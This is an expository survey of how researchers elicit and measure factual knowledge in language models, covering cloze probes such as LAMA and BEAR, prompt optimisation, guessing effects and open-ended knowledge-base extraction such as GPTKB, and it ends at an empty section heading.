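# Eliciting factual knowledge from language models by open-ended generation

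## What does it mean for a language model to know a fact?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Training adjusts the program's numerical settings (its weights) until its predictions fit a very large body of human writing, and much of the factual content of that writing ends up in the weights. Researchers cannot read these facts directly from the weights, so they get the model to produce them as text, which they call eliciting or probing the model's knowledge. Some ask for one chosen fact at a time, while others name a subject and let the model write freely about it. Both methods require a view of what counts as the model knowing a fact, and researchers differ on this.

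### How a language model produces text

Give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and it will probably respond with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, uses this example to separate two questions. The user takes the model to be answering a question about the Moon. The model computes which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of the text it was trained on. Strictly speaking, as Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, puts it, a language model is just a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and its output is a probability for every token that could follow. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole:

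$$p(w_1, \dots, w_N) = \prod_{t} p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

The input text is called the prompt, and the output text is called the continuation. To produce a continuation, a surrounding program repeatedly runs the function, picks one token from the distribution and adds it to the prompt. The program can always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, or draw one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. With sampling, the same prompt may yield "Warsaw" on one run and "Paris" on the next. Some older models, notably Google's BERT from 2018, instead predict a hidden word anywhere in a sentence from the words on both sides of it. Much of the early research on factual knowledge used BERT.

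A model fresh from this training is called a base model, and it only continues text. It may follow a question with an answer, or with another question if the prompt looks like the start of a quiz. Shanahan describes how developers can get it to hold a conversation by placing a hidden passage before the user's words. The passage introduces a dialogue with a clever and knowledgeable assistant, which makes an answer the most likely continuation. A chat model has usually also been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on example answers or people's ratings, so it follows requests with less need for such a passage. It still predicts tokens, but fine-tuning has shifted its predictions towards what the raters approved of.

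A chat model given half a sentence may finish it sensibly without stating the fact being tested. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) allowed for this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* by testing each fact twice, once with an unfinished passage and once with a question at the end of the same passage.

### Facts as triples

An entity is a named person, place, organisation, work or event, such as Marie Curie. A relation is a type of link between an entity and a value, such as "place of birth". Together they form a triple, which states one fact as subject, relation and object, as in (Marie Curie, place of birth, Warsaw). A knowledge base is an organised store of triples. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, holds about 1.62 billion statements on 113 million entities, according to *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

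A language model's parametric knowledge is whatever it can produce from its trained weights alone, without a web search or a document in the prompt. The model contains no table of (subject, relation, object) triples. Researchers use triples as a convenient way to write that knowledge down and compare it with a reference, but some facts don't fit the format. Calderon and colleagues took their facts from Wikipedia prose and treated them as whole propositions, because the relations were often too complex for a short label.

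### Rival meanings of "know"

The simplest definition comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the test set LAMA. By this definition, a model knows (Dante, born-in, Florence) if it fills the blank in a single sentence, "Dante was born in ___", with "Florence".

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023), in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, needed a broader definition because they wanted to collect whatever a model would state about an entity. They adopt what they call a dispositional view, in which whatever the model states counts as one of its beliefs and the true beliefs count as its knowledge. This definition is convenient, but it requires much less than the philosophical position it borrows from. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) summarizes that position as holding that to believe something is to have a suitable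 set of dispositions across many actual and possible circumstances. One statement on one occasion is slight evidence of that. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, point out that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is ___" with Berlin and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called ___" with Hamburg. Taken literally, Cohen and colleagues' definition implies that this model has two conflicting beliefs and that the true one counts as knowledge.

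Fierro and colleagues translate five philosophical accounts of knowledge into tests for language models, and whether a model knows a fact can depend heavily on which account is used. The strictest account requires the model to believe the fact, which must be true, to believe everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. They tested a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed that they are, but it also answered that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do, so it does not know the fact on the strict account. It does know the fact on an account that requires a justified true belief, because it could explain step by step why a platypus counts as a mammal. It also passes a pragmatic account, which requires only that the belief and its relevant consequences hold up most of the time. The other demanding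 account requires the belief to arise purely from an aim at truth, and how to test a model for that is an open question.

The weakest sense of "know" allows a model to know falsehoods. Fierro and colleagues derive it from the view that knowledge is *sui generis*, a basic notion that can't be defined by any combination of truth, belief and justification. In its extreme form, a model knows whatever it outputs. They advise against using it, and in their survey of 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, 84% of the philosophers disagreed with it. Hu and colleagues nevertheless use this sense for their own results. They extracted 101 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, some of them false and some inconsistent, such as marriages recorded for only one spouse. They call the collection a "knowledge base" because the field uses that term, but would find "belief base" equally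 appropriate. "Belief base" seems better, since in ordinary English nobody can know something false.

All of these definitions judge a model by what it puts out. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object that a single answer depends on the decoding method and the phrasing, and that a model can even generate a wrong answer while giving a right one a higher probability. They define knowledge as ranking. For a question $q$, they pair every correct answer $a$ with every plausible wrong answer $\tilde{a}$ and count how often a scoring method $S$ puts the correct one higher:

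$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

For example, a question about the capital of France might have "Paris" and "the city of Paris" as correct answers and London, Lyon and New York as wrong ones, which gives six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If Lyon scores higher than "the city of Paris" but the correct answer scores higher in the other five pairs, $K_q$ is 5/6. Averaging $K_q$ over paraphrases of the question gives the degree to which the model knows the fact, where 1 is perfect knowledge.

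The score used to rank answers can come from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or from a classifier trained on the model's internal computations. If the classifier's score ranks answers better than any score based on output probabilities, the model has hidden knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues found hidden knowledge in all three models they tested. Ranking makes knowledge a matter of degree, which is probably right. But it requires a question and a list of candidate answers, so it is hard to apply to a page of free text.

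Shanahan objects to the whole vocabulary of knowing and believing. In the 2022 paper he argues that a bare model does not "really" know anything, because it processes sentences that state facts the same way as any others. A model can predict "Burundi" after a phrase about Rwanda's southern neighbour, but predicting the next word is different from knowing where Burundi is. The same model predicts "little" after "Twinkle, twinkle", which doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. He holds that belief requires the ability to change one's mind in light of evidence from the world, which a sequence predictor on its own cannot access. He does accept that a model "encodes" or "contains" knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. In the 2024 note he explains that he was making a point about the proper use of words, not a metaphysical denial. He considers "belief" misleading for a passive function, but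 less so as developers add conversation, images, tools and a body.

The objection has less force against systems that act. *AI Wellbeing* surveys theories of belief and concludes that almost all of them would allow that language agents, systems built around a language model, have beliefs. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adds behavioural evidence. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 differently worded requests about the same uncertain case, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single inferred number, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. For the most capable models, it ranked those answers correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, against 50% by chance; it did much worse for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder leave the philosophical question open, and they tested uncertain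 judgements rather than remembered facts such as a birthplace. Still, "belief" looks like a more useful description of a strong model in 2026 than it was of BERT.

Which side is right matters little for eliciting facts, because Shanahan's use of "encodes" already implies that the weights contain something to find. The dispute does affect how much a researcher may conclude from one true sentence that a model generates.

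### Three ways of asking

Suppose a researcher wants to find out what a model has stored about Marie Curie. They can give it a cloze prompt, which is a sentence with a gap to fill, such as "Marie Curie was born in ___". They can ask, "Where was Marie Curie born?" Or they can write "Tell me about Marie Curie", without specifying which facts to include.

Fill-in-the-blank prompts and questions test relations that the researcher picked beforehand. The answers are short and easy to check against a knowledge base, but they reveal only the knowledge that the test's designer thought to ask about, a limit Hu and colleagues call availability bias. In open-ended generation, the model produces the relations as well as the answers. When Cohen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 only the name of an entity and had it generate the relations, they obtained triples such as (Boston Celtics, championships, 17),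 which falls outside Wikidata's scheme of relations. Because no answer key exists in advance, somebody has to break the text into separate claims and check each one.

### Why silence is not ignorance

However the researcher asks for a fact, a model's failure to produce it does not prove that the model lacks it. Petroni and colleagues compared this to a knowledge base that files employment under "works-for" and returns nothing for the query "is-working-for", although the record is there. A prompt can likewise fail to retrieve a stored fact, so a test measures a lower bound on what the model has stored. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, observed that "Obama worked as a ___" may succeed where "Obama is a ___ by profession" fails. They raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching automatically for better prompts, without changing the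 model.

Calderon and colleagues have since measured the gap in much stronger models. They say that a model *encodes* a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting that resembles its training data, typically a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the answer. It *knows* the fact only if it answers correctly across different phrasings and in both directions, from subject to object and back. A question counts as answered correctly if more than half of the model's gradable responses to it are correct. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the 2,150 facts in the test, but they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12% even when they could generate intermediate reasoning first. For example, a model might state where the band Oasis played its first gig but be unable to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk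 club. Models often picked the right answer to such reversed questions from a list when they could not produce it themselves, which suggests that they did not simply lack the information. The facts all come from Wikipedia, so the encoding rates may well be lower for more obscure material.

In open-ended generation, a model may also omit facts it knows, because a short text leaves out most of what it could include and because the output varies from run to run. Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini 100 times for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush. It returned about 21 triples in 52 of the runs and an average of 38 in another 32. Anyone who ran the request once and got the shorter list would have considerably underestimated how many facts the model could produce.

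### Why a true statement may be luck

Right answers do not always come from stored facts, although the lower-bound argument assumes that they do. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have stored the author's birthplace, or it may only be relying on the fact that her name sounds Swedish, and the output is the same in both cases.

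With BERT, guessing accounted for much of the apparent knowledge. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a counterpart to LAMA with the same relations, but in which each possible answer to a relation came up equally often. Precision, the share of blanks for which the model's top choice was right, fell from 30.36% to 16.47%. The model still favoured the same few popular answers, and for most relations its predictions were similar even when the researchers hid the subject's name. They also found that, for the relation "work location", one of Jiang and colleagues' improved prompts, "x was born in y", scored 40.25%, against 11.01% for "x used to work in y". The higher-scoring prompt describes the wrong relation, but it steers the model towards cities that are common answers in the test. So at least part of the rise from 31.1% to 39.6% was probably due to better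 guessing and did not give a tighter bound on what BERT had stored.

Newer tests try to screen out guesses. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that the surrounding passage does not give away. Even so, when models reasoned before answering, they answered correctly on 5 to 20% of the facts classed as neither encoded nor known. Some of these answers may be inferences from other facts, or facts that the encoding test missed, but some may be educated guesses.

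Philosophers mostly agree that a lucky guess is not knowledge, either because it isn't a belief or because it isn't justified. Under the definition that Cohen and colleagues use, a true statement counts as knowledge even if the model guessed it. This matters particularly in free writing, where the model also chooses what to state. "She received several honours for her work" is true of many scientists with an encyclopedia entry, and a fact-checker would have to accept it for any of them, even if the model's weights contained no information about her.

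## How do fixed-relation probes work, and what do they miss?

The designer of a fixed-relation probe picks the relations in advance and asks about one specific value at a time, which avoids statements as vague as "She received several honours". Many later probes follow the design of LAMA, which Petroni and colleagues released in 2019, and reuse its data or try to correct its faults.

### How LAMA turns a fact into a score

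LAMA draws its facts from four sources. The last column of the table gives the share of facts for which BERT-large, the strongest model in the original study, ranked the correct answer first.

| Source | Content | Relations | Facts | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Births and deaths of people, from Wikipedia | 3 | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | Wikidata triples matched to Wikipedia text | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3% |
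| ConceptNet | Common-sense links, such as what birds can do | 16 | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | Reading-comprehension questions | none fixed | 305 | 17.4% |

For each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, Petroni and colleagues wrote one template by hand, such as "[subject] was born in [object]". For ConceptNet, they took existing sentences that mentioned both the subject and the object, then hid the object. They reworded the SQuAD questions, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

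Petroni and colleagues required every answer to be a single token, because they thought the extra settings needed to produce several tokens in a row would obscure what they wanted to measure. They also made all the models choose from the same list of about 21,000 tokens, because a model with a larger vocabulary would otherwise have had more wrong answers to rank below the right one.

Jiang and colleagues write the procedure as a formula. For a subject $x$ and the template $t_r$ of a relation $r$, the predicted object is

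$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y' \in \mathcal{V}} P(y' \mid x, t_r)$$

where $\mathcal{V}$ is the list of candidate tokens. In words, put every candidate in the blank and take the one to which the model gives the highest probability. The fact scores 1 if that token is the right object and 0 if it isn't. This measure is precision at 1. Precision at 10 is more lenient and gives the point if the right object is among the ten most probable tokens. Either way, "precision" here is a hit rate over questions, and not the share of true statements in a text.

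For the triple (Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, place of birth, Florence), the template produces "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___". BERT-large's five most probable answers were Rome (about 17%), Florence (17%), Naples (15%), Milan (9%) and Bologna (8%), converted from rounded log probabilities. Rome ranked just above Florence, so the fact scores 0 at precision 1 and 1 at precision 10. Neither score describes the result very well, since one would expect similar probabilities for these five Italian cities from a model that had only identified Conti as Italian.

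### The results of 2019

BERT-large did about as well on T-REx as a conventional relation-extraction program, which scored 33.8%, even though that program was given sentences stating the facts and generous help in matching names to entities. On the SQuAD questions, DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia before it answers, got 37.5% right on its first choice, against 17.4% for BERT-large. With ten guesses, the gap narrowed to 63.5% against 57.1%. BERT-large had no documents to search and had not been trained to answer questions. Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models might become an alternative to knowledge bases extracted from text.

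The average combines very different scores for different types of relation. BERT-large scored 74.5% on one-to-one relations, which in LAMA means capitals and the countries they belong to. It scored 34.2% on relations such as place of birth, where many subjects share an object, and 24.3% on many-to-many relations such as "shares border with". A program that always named the most common object for each relation would have scored about 22% on the many-to-many relations, so BERT-large's score there is little evidence of knowledge.

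### Does better wording uncover facts or supply them?

BERT's top completion for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel. When the prompt was changed to "DirectX is created by ___", its top completion was Microsoft, which is correct. Jiang and colleagues collected alternative wordings by searching Wikipedia for phrases that link known subjects and objects, and by translating templates into German and back. For the relation between athletes and their positions, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23.2 points.

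Some answers come up far more often than others, which inflates the overall accuracy. Jiang and colleagues therefore also calculated accuracy separately for each distinct answer and averaged the results, so that "French" counts no more than "Malayalam" among native languages. By this measure, always giving the most common answer scores 2.2% instead of 22.0%. Their best combination of prompts improves the accuracy of BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, by 3.8 points (from 22.8% to 26.6%) instead of 8.5.

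*AutoPrompt* (2020), by Taylor Shin and colleagues, used an algorithm to search for prompts. The algorithm starts with placeholder tokens after the subject's name, then repeatedly replaces one with the token that should most raise the probability of the correct answers in a training set. The resulting prompts are mostly gibberish (one run produced "m³ badminton pieces internationally representing" for citizenship), but they reached 42.2% on T-REx. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped the requirement that a prompt consist of words. Their method, OptiPrompt, directly adjusts the lists of numbers that represent input tokens in the model, and it reached 48.6%.

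Zhong and colleagues showed that a prompt can pick up answers to LAMA's facts from training facts that do not overlap with them, because facts of the same relation share patterns. They trained a simple classifier on only the words in subjects' names and the matching objects, and it predicted 24.6% of the LAMA facts without any language model. For instance, it had learned that an organisation with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA. They also used OptiPrompt to optimise prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which cannot contain any facts, and the prompts still produced some correct answers. One of *AutoPrompt*'s prompts, for the relation "position held", made the pretrained BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test.

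To estimate how much this mattered, Zhong and colleagues split the T-REx facts into two groups. The easy group contains every fact that at least one of three models could predict from the training set alone, and the hard group contains the rest.

| Type of prompt | All 34,039 facts | 10,546 easy facts | 23,493 hard facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| Best mined or paraphrased wording | 34.1% | 47.0% | 25.6% |
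| Searched tokens | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Optimised numbers | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

The tokens found by *AutoPrompt*'s search beat the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on the easy facts but by only 2.4 on the hard ones. OptiPrompt's gain of 8.7 points on the hard facts looks more like real recall, though Zhong and colleagues warn that some of those facts may be predictable in ways their three models did not capture. A hand-written prompt probably understates what a model has stored, but an optimised prompt's score is not a lower bound, because some of its correct answers come from the prompt.

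### Names, negation and distraction

Even a hand-written question can contain clues to its answer. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) asked BERT for the native languages of French-speaking actors. BERT answered French for Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, whose name sounds Italian. To measure how much these clues raised the score, they first deleted every question whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. That removed 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers. Then they deleted questions about people whenever BERT associated the person's first or last name with the correct language, city or country. BERT-base's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first deletion and to 20.2% after the second.

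The remaining questions were probably not just about more obscure things. Poerner and colleagues also tested a version of BERT in which they replaced each name with a numerical representation of the entity, learned from Wikipedia's text and links. That version could not use the spelling of the name, and its score fell by less than one point over the same deletions. However, the filter can also remove questions about facts that BERT has stored. For example, BERT may well have stored the fact that Marais spoke French, but this knowledge can't count towards its score if the question is removed.

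Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, changed the meaning of the question instead. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at a slightly higher probability for the negated sentence. Across the many-to-one relations in T-REx, inserting "not" left the top answer unchanged 45% of the time. The two answers about birds are hard to describe as knowledge that birds can fly, because an association between "birds" and "fly" would produce both.

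In a second experiment, Kassner and Schütze put a misleading word in front of questions that BERT-large had answered correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", for example, the model now answered "talk". When the misleading word was a wrong answer that the model already ranked highly, BERT-large lost 60% of its correct answers on many-to-one relations, compared with 22% for a random word. Putting twenty neutral sentences between the word and the question reduced the loss only to 41%. They conclude that BERT mostly matches patterns rather than recalling facts. The negation results are better evidence for this than the distraction results, because a distraction could also block the recall of a fact that the model has stored. Both experiments used models from 2018 and 2019, and even then the failures could be fixed with extra training. After training on made-up sentences labelled true or false,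 BERT classified new ones without error.

Kassner and Schütze also point out that LAMA doesn't let a model answer "I don't know." Some token always has the highest probability, and LAMA counts that token as the model's answer.

### BEAR redesigns the test

LAMA also became impractical as models changed. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024), which proposes a replacement, lists its problems. The blank can fall anywhere in a sentence, which suits BERT but not the GPT family, since those models only continue text from left to right. The one-token rule excludes more answers as vocabularies diverge. RoBERTa, for example, splits 88% of the names of UN member countries into several tokens. The answers are also skewed: 72% of those in the relation that places things on continents are Antarctica, apparently because random sampling from Wikidata brings in many small islands off its coast. LAMA also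 counts some right answers as wrong. Its only answer to "Germany shares a border with ___" is Poland, so a model that answers Denmark gets no credit.

BEAR has no blank. For each fact, the test program writes out one full sentence per candidate answer, and the model's probabilities decide which sentence is the most likely. For the capital of Uganda, Wiland and colleagues give this illustration:

- The capital of Uganda is Kampala: −6.2
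- The capital of Uganda is Bandar Seri Begawan: −7.1
- The capital of Uganda is Thimphu: −8.4
- The capital of Uganda is Buenos Aires: −9.8

Each number is a log-likelihood, the sum of the log probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence. The sentence with Kampala has the highest, so the model's answer counts as correct. Answers can be any length. The method works for both kinds of model, because for BERT and its relatives one can approximate the sum by masking one token at a time.

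The standard version has 7,731 facts in 60 relations, with three templates for each relation. Within a relation, every answer is correct equally often, so a model gains nothing by always choosing the most popular one. Random choice scores 4.7%, BERT-large 19.9%, and Llama-2-13B, the best of the 22 models tested, 66.9%. These scores are not comparable with LAMA's, because choosing Kampala from a list is easier than producing it without one.

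The wording still matters for some models. When Wiland and colleagues asked about governmental seats instead of capitals, BERT-base's accuracy dropped by about 80%, while the Llama 2 models' accuracy didn't drop. The two terms don't always refer to the same city, but that explains only a small part of BERT-base's drop. Stronger models may therefore depend less on phrasing. However, *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024), which tests each fact with many prompts, found that models hold more knowledge than even the best single template elicits.

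### Availability bias

To make BEAR fair, Wiland and colleagues had to narrow the set of relations it tests. They started with 234 relations from an earlier test and discarded two thirds of them by hand. They dropped "place of residence" because people move, and "made from material" because Wikidata often lists only the main materials, so a correct answer could look wrong. They dropped "country" because it connects things as different as ships, websites and technical standards, and no template suits them all. These decisions are sensible, but each one excludes facts that a model might know.

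Judging a model's knowledge by a fixed set of relations is a form of availability bias, the psychological term for judging by whatever comes to mind most easily. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, point out that even a high score neither shows that a model's knowledge is broad nor rules out false beliefs. For example, a probe that tests only birthplace, native language and employer would give full marks to a model that has those facts right for Marie Curie but has a false story about her work in the First World War.

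None of these repairs removes this limit. A better prompt gets more out of a relation already on the list, but as *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) notes, it cannot reveal knowledge outside the test's scope. Balancing the answers and using names that don't hint at them make the score for a listed relation more trustworthy. Calderon and colleagues took facts from Wikipedia prose instead of following a list of relations, but they still had to choose their questions before any model answered them. An open request avoids this limit because it doesn't specify which facts the model should state. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) uses this method on a large scale, repeating the request for each new entity that the model names. The results still depend on the prompt, and Hu and colleagues accept that they too give only a lower bound on the model's knowledge.

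The choice of relations probably also explains some of the disagreement over whether language models know anything. Safavi and Koutra (2021) reviewed the early probing work in *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* and observed that studies reached different conclusions because they set different standards for what a model should know.

Limiting a model to a list of relations affects its answers even when it can choose which facts to state. Giordano and Razniewski asked models for everything they knew about an entity, and sometimes told them to use only the relations of Wikidata or of Schema.org, a standard vocabulary for describing web content. With the fixed vocabulary, a larger share of the models' statements was correct, but the statements covered less of what the reference documents contained. A test restricted to standard relations may therefore overstate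 a model's accuracy, if the model handles those relations best.

### What fixed relations do well

A fixed list of facts has a known total, so a probe can measure how much of it a model misses. BERT-large missed about two thirds of the T-REx facts, and researchers can list which ones. Free text, such as a biography written by a model, has no known total to compare against. Even if every sentence is true, the biography may omit most of the important facts, and readers can't tell that from the text alone.

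Every model also gets the same questions, and a short program can mark the answers. This let Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts from 50 Wikidata relations. They avoided templates because wording can leak information. For example, the template "x is elected y" performs better than "x has the position of y", but "elected" also rules out professors. To ask for Einstein's year of birth, they instead gave the model a list such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue.

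On T-REx, with four models, this method extracted 61% of the facts on average, against 45% for hand-written prompts. Part of the difference comes from format. When the models chose among 100 given answers, and so didn't have to guess what an answer should look like, the lead shrank to 78% against 71%. The method also needs many examples, and they have to be correct. Llama-2-7B gave the right birth year for the physicist Peter Grünberg after four correct examples, but not after one, and not when some of the years in the list were wrong. Examples can also hint at the type of answer expected. Cao and colleagues had found that they taught BERT to answer with a city, for example, but hardly helped it find the right city.

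The comparison produced results that would be hard to get from free text. Larger models yielded more facts, but models of the same family differed in which facts they yielded, even with the same training data. Wu and colleagues could extract fewer facts from a model after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* reports a similar effect. The facts may still be in the model, since a model trained for conversation may just be worse at continuing a bare list of names and years.

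### Complete answers: the shared tasks

LAMA treats each question as having exactly one answer. Since 2022, the LM-KBC competitions have required complete answers instead, and the AKBC Shared Task 2026 continues the series. Each system receives a subject and a relation and must return every correct object, or an empty list if there are none, as with New Zealand's land borders. This fixes two of LAMA's faults by allowing several answers or none. It also tests whether a system recognizes that no answer exists, which free text rarely reveals, since few biographies of a living person mention that the person has no place of death.

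The 2026 task has six relations: the land borders of countries, the cities where people died, the capacity of venues, the winners of awards, the stock exchanges where companies trade, and the area of places. Systems may not look anything up, fine-tune their model or use one with more than 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of a model), so the results say little about the largest models. The main measure is F1, which combines the share of returned objects that are correct ($P$) with the share of correct objects that the system returned ($R$):

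$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

If a country has four neighbours and the system lists three of them and nothing else, $P$ is 1, $R$ is 0.75 and $F_1$ is about 0.86. The overall score is the average over all 475 test questions.

*REAP* (Bui, Do and Nguyen, 2026) describes a system that scored 0.62, compared with 0.30 for the organisers' baseline, which uses a smaller model. The system uses Mistral-Small-24B, with a separate strategy for each relation. For borders, the prompt tells the model to go through the country's east, west, south and north. For awards, the system asks six times, mostly about different periods, and merges the lists. For deaths and stock exchanges, the model must first check whether an answer exists. On the validation questions, the full system scored 0.65. It scored 0.57 without the check for empty answers, and 0.43 when the model was asked directly, without step-by-step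 reasoning. The model's weights were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from how the system questioned it.

The results also vary widely by relation. REAP scored 0.95 on land borders, 0.77 on areas and 0.73 on stock exchanges, but 0.53 on cities of death, 0.37 on awards and 0.23 on venue capacities, where the model often confused a stadium with a larger one of a similar name. Some of the prompts also supply relevant knowledge. The capacity prompt gives plausible ranges, 1,000 to 35,000 seats for a small venue and up to 100,000 for a large national stadium, so an answer within the range is partly due to the prompt. Bui and colleagues could write such instructions because they knew all six relations beforehand, and a seventh relation would need a new strategy.

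## How does an open-ended prompt bring out facts about an entity?

An open-ended prompt specifies only the entity and the model selects the facts, so no separate strategy is needed for each relation. But every request also implies a genre and often a length, and both affect which facts appear.

### Four ways to ask

| Prompt | What it leaves open | What it still fixes |
|---|---|---|
| "Vannevar Bush was" | Nearly everything, including whether the text stays on the subject | The grammar of the next few words |
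| "Tell me some facts about Vannevar Bush" | Which facts, how many and in what order | That the reply consists of facts about him |
| "Write an encyclopedia article about Vannevar Bush" | Which facts, and how much space each gets | Genre, tone and usually length |
| "List everything you know about Vannevar Bush as triples" | Relations and values | Short, separate statements |

An unfinished sentence is hard to use as a test of knowledge because a model may continue it without describing the entity. Given "Vannevar Bush was", a base model may write "an American engineer", but it may also write "late for the meeting", as if starting a story. Xu, Namazifar and colleagues (2023), in *KILM*, made this kind of prompt more dependable. They further trained BART, an older model that can fill gaps of any length, on Wikipedia passages in which a short description followed an entity's name. The model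 could then describe an entity by filling an empty slot after its name. For organisations in news stories, human judges accepted the output as a descriptive phrase 97% of the time, compared with 26% for the small version of BART before this training. The training passages also contained facts about the entities, so they may have added knowledge as well as teaching the format.

The prompt "Tell me some facts" keeps a chat model on the subject but doesn't specify length or style. The model's fine-tuning determines both, and the model usually gives a handful of well-known points. A researcher who gets eight facts this way can't infer much about whether the model could have given many more.

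A request for an article specifies much more. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from their weights alone. For each subject, the model first proposes six or seven section headings, and the next prompt requires it to use exactly those headings in that order. That prompt also sets a length of about 716 words, the average for Wikipedia, and requires 50 to 100 links to other named entities for a famous subject, or 15 to 30 for a lesser-known one. This quota probably fills the articles with people and institutions and leaves less room for, say, an explanation of how Bush's analogue computer worked. The prompt also makes no provision for a subject the model doesn't know, so it sets the same length for a village as for a capital city.

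To build GPTKB, a collection of 101 million triples, Hu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini to list all the facts it knew about a subject, and to return an empty list if it didn't know the subject or the subject was not a named entity. It returned an empty list for about half of the 5.8 million names it received. The prompt required only one relation, "instanceOf", which specifies what kind of thing the entity is.

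Hu and colleagues also included a cue in the prompt that there may be 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, and only 5 or 10 for less popular ones. They added it because models otherwise returned lists of similar length for every subject, and the researchers expected far more triples for Einstein than for most other entities. With the cue, the lists clustered around the numbers in the prompt: 860,000 entities had exactly 10 triples, 66,000 had exactly 50, and most of the others were close to one or the other. The length of a list therefore reflects the model's estimate of the subject's popularity more than the number of facts it had stored.

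A name can also be ambiguous. "Munich" is a city and a 2005 film, and a prompt containing only the name doesn't show which one the researcher means. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) includes a short description of the entity in the prompt. Without one, the model tends to describe the better-known entity with that name. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, which examines 100 million triples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, gives an example from the musical *Hamilton*. The model named Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the character Alexander Hamilton, but when prompted to list facts about her, it described the historical person instead of the character.

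### How a name leads to facts

The name "Vannevar Bush" appears in many passages of a model's training data, often soon followed by words such as "engineer", "MIT" and "memex" (his imagined desk for storing and linking documents). When a prompt includes the name, the model assigns higher probability to those words, even if the prompt doesn't ask about his job or employer.

The text the model has already written then narrows its next prediction. After "Vannevar Bush was an American", the word "engineer" is likely. Biographies often describe a person's birth or education after their profession, so the model may continue with "He was born in". It has then in effect written its own cloze prompt, which it can complete with "Everett, Massachusetts" as it would in a fixed-relation probe.

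For triples, the rule for multiplying probabilities splits this process into two parts. Ignoring whatever is already on the list, the probability that the model states relation $r$ with object $o$ for subject $s$ is

$$P(r, o \mid s) = P(r \mid s) \times P(o \mid s, r)$$

Open-ended elicitation measures the product of two probabilities, the probability that the model mentions the relation $r$ and the probability that it then gives the object in question. A fixed-relation probe supplies $r$, so it measures only the second. Suppose a model names a politician's religion correctly 95% of the time when asked, but mentions religion in only 4% of its descriptions. The correct fact then appears in 3.8% of them.

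The same process explains why a model can write fluently about a person it has little information about. If the name was rare in the training data, the weights may hold almost nothing specific about that person. But biographies still contain the words "was born in", so the model writes them and then makes an educated guess at the place.

The exact form of the name matters too. GPTKB contains separate entries for "The Elbe River", "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "river Elbe" and "Elbe", each with its own list of facts. Much of the content overlaps, but three of the entries put the river's length at 1,094 km and two at 1,091 km. A researcher who tried only one of the five names would not have noticed the inconsistency.

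### What the model leaves out

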